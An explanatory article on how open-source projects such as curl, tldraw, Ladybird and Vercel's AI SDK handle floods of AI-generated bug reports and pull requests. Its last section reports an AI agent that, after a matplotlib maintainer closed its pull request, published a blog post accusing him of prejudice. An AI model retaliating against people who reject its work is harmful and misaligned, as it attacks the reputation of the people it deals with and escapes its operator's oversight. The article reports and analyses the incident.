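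Open-source software projects have tried several of these restrictions against floods of AI-generated work. Outsiders traditionally propose changes to a project's public code through pull requests, which a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, writing a contribution used to take enough effort to discourage people who didn't care about the project. AI tools can now generate one in seconds, but reviewing it takes as long as before.

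The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of real security flaws and received many invented ones. LWN recounts what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried in response. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat.

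The project then stopped paying for reports in early 2026. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes this as an attempt to remove the incentive for low-quality submissions. In the spammer's formula, the change lowered the value of a successful message instead of raising the cost of sending one.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem by April. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and someone still has to read the better ones. The end of the rewards may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the project had also moved its reporting to GitHub and then back to HackerOne, and AI models were getting better at finding real flaws.

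Other projects stopped accepting code from outsiders. In *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026), the founder of the drawing tool tldraw explains why the project began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Many looked correct and passed the project's tests, but the people who sent them had ignored the instructions for contributors and had sent dozens of other pull requests to dozens of projects.

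Some of the worst submissions started with Ruiz's own AI tool, which turned hasty notes into professional-looking bug reports. When the tool misinterpreted a note, the report described a bug that didn't exist, and contributors' agents then wrote code to fix it. Nobody was acting in bad faith. A limit on submissions would have reduced the damage, but so would a label warning that no person had checked the report.

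Ruiz still wants outsiders to report problems and discuss designs. The team can now generate code so easily that reviewing a stranger's version may take more effort than it saves. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that the coding framework Flue has a similar policy of converting every outside pull request into a bug report or a discussion. This keeps the contributor's information but discards the code, which takes a lot of work to check.

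The clearest gains come from projects that use their own agents to work through the backlog. Latent Space reports that Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Four weeks after Vercel deployed agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them, the agents were writing 25 to 35% of accepted changes and closing 70 to 80% of issues. These are Vercel's own figures, and they don't measure the quality of the changes. But they suggest that a project can refuse outside code and still use AI-generated code.

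The losses to projects are harder to count. Ladybird, a web browser in development, stopped accepting public pull requests in June 2026. The Stack reports that Ladybird has had over 1,200 contributors and now offers no other route for submitting code. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, acknowledges that many outside contributions were valuable and that many of the maintainers started by sending code to projects they cared about. If newcomers can't do the same, projects will need another way to find their next maintainers. The creator of Flue told Latent Space that this risk remains unsolved.

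Some projects accept outside contributions only under certain conditions. GitHub lets maintainers restrict pull requests to existing collaborators, and has considered requiring contributors to link each pull request to an issue, such as a bug report. Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, admits contributors only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. GitHub warns that such restrictions can most affect first-time contributors acting in good faith. No project discussed here reports how many such contributors it turned away, and a project that closes every outside submission unread cannot find out.

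### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Refusing an agent's work can also lead it to retaliate. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

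The project required a person to be involved in every contribution, partly to limit the work for its volunteers. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, adds that the project had set the task aside for beginners. Writing up the task had taken longer than making the change would have, and that effort is wasted on an agent that won't become a regular contributor. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

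About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. A rate limit would not have prevented this, because the agent needed only one post. Banning its GitHub account would not necessarily have removed the post from the agent's own blog.

It is unclear how much a person directed the attack. A later post in the series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* shows that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that period. That pattern suggests it was running unattended, but its operator could have told it beforehand to retaliate against critics. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an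 agent could contribute to open-source software.

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable. In this case, a registered contact would have let the maintainers reach the operator on the first day, and the operator could have shut the agent down or changed its instructions. Registration would be less useful against an operator who ordered the attack and signed up under someone else's name.
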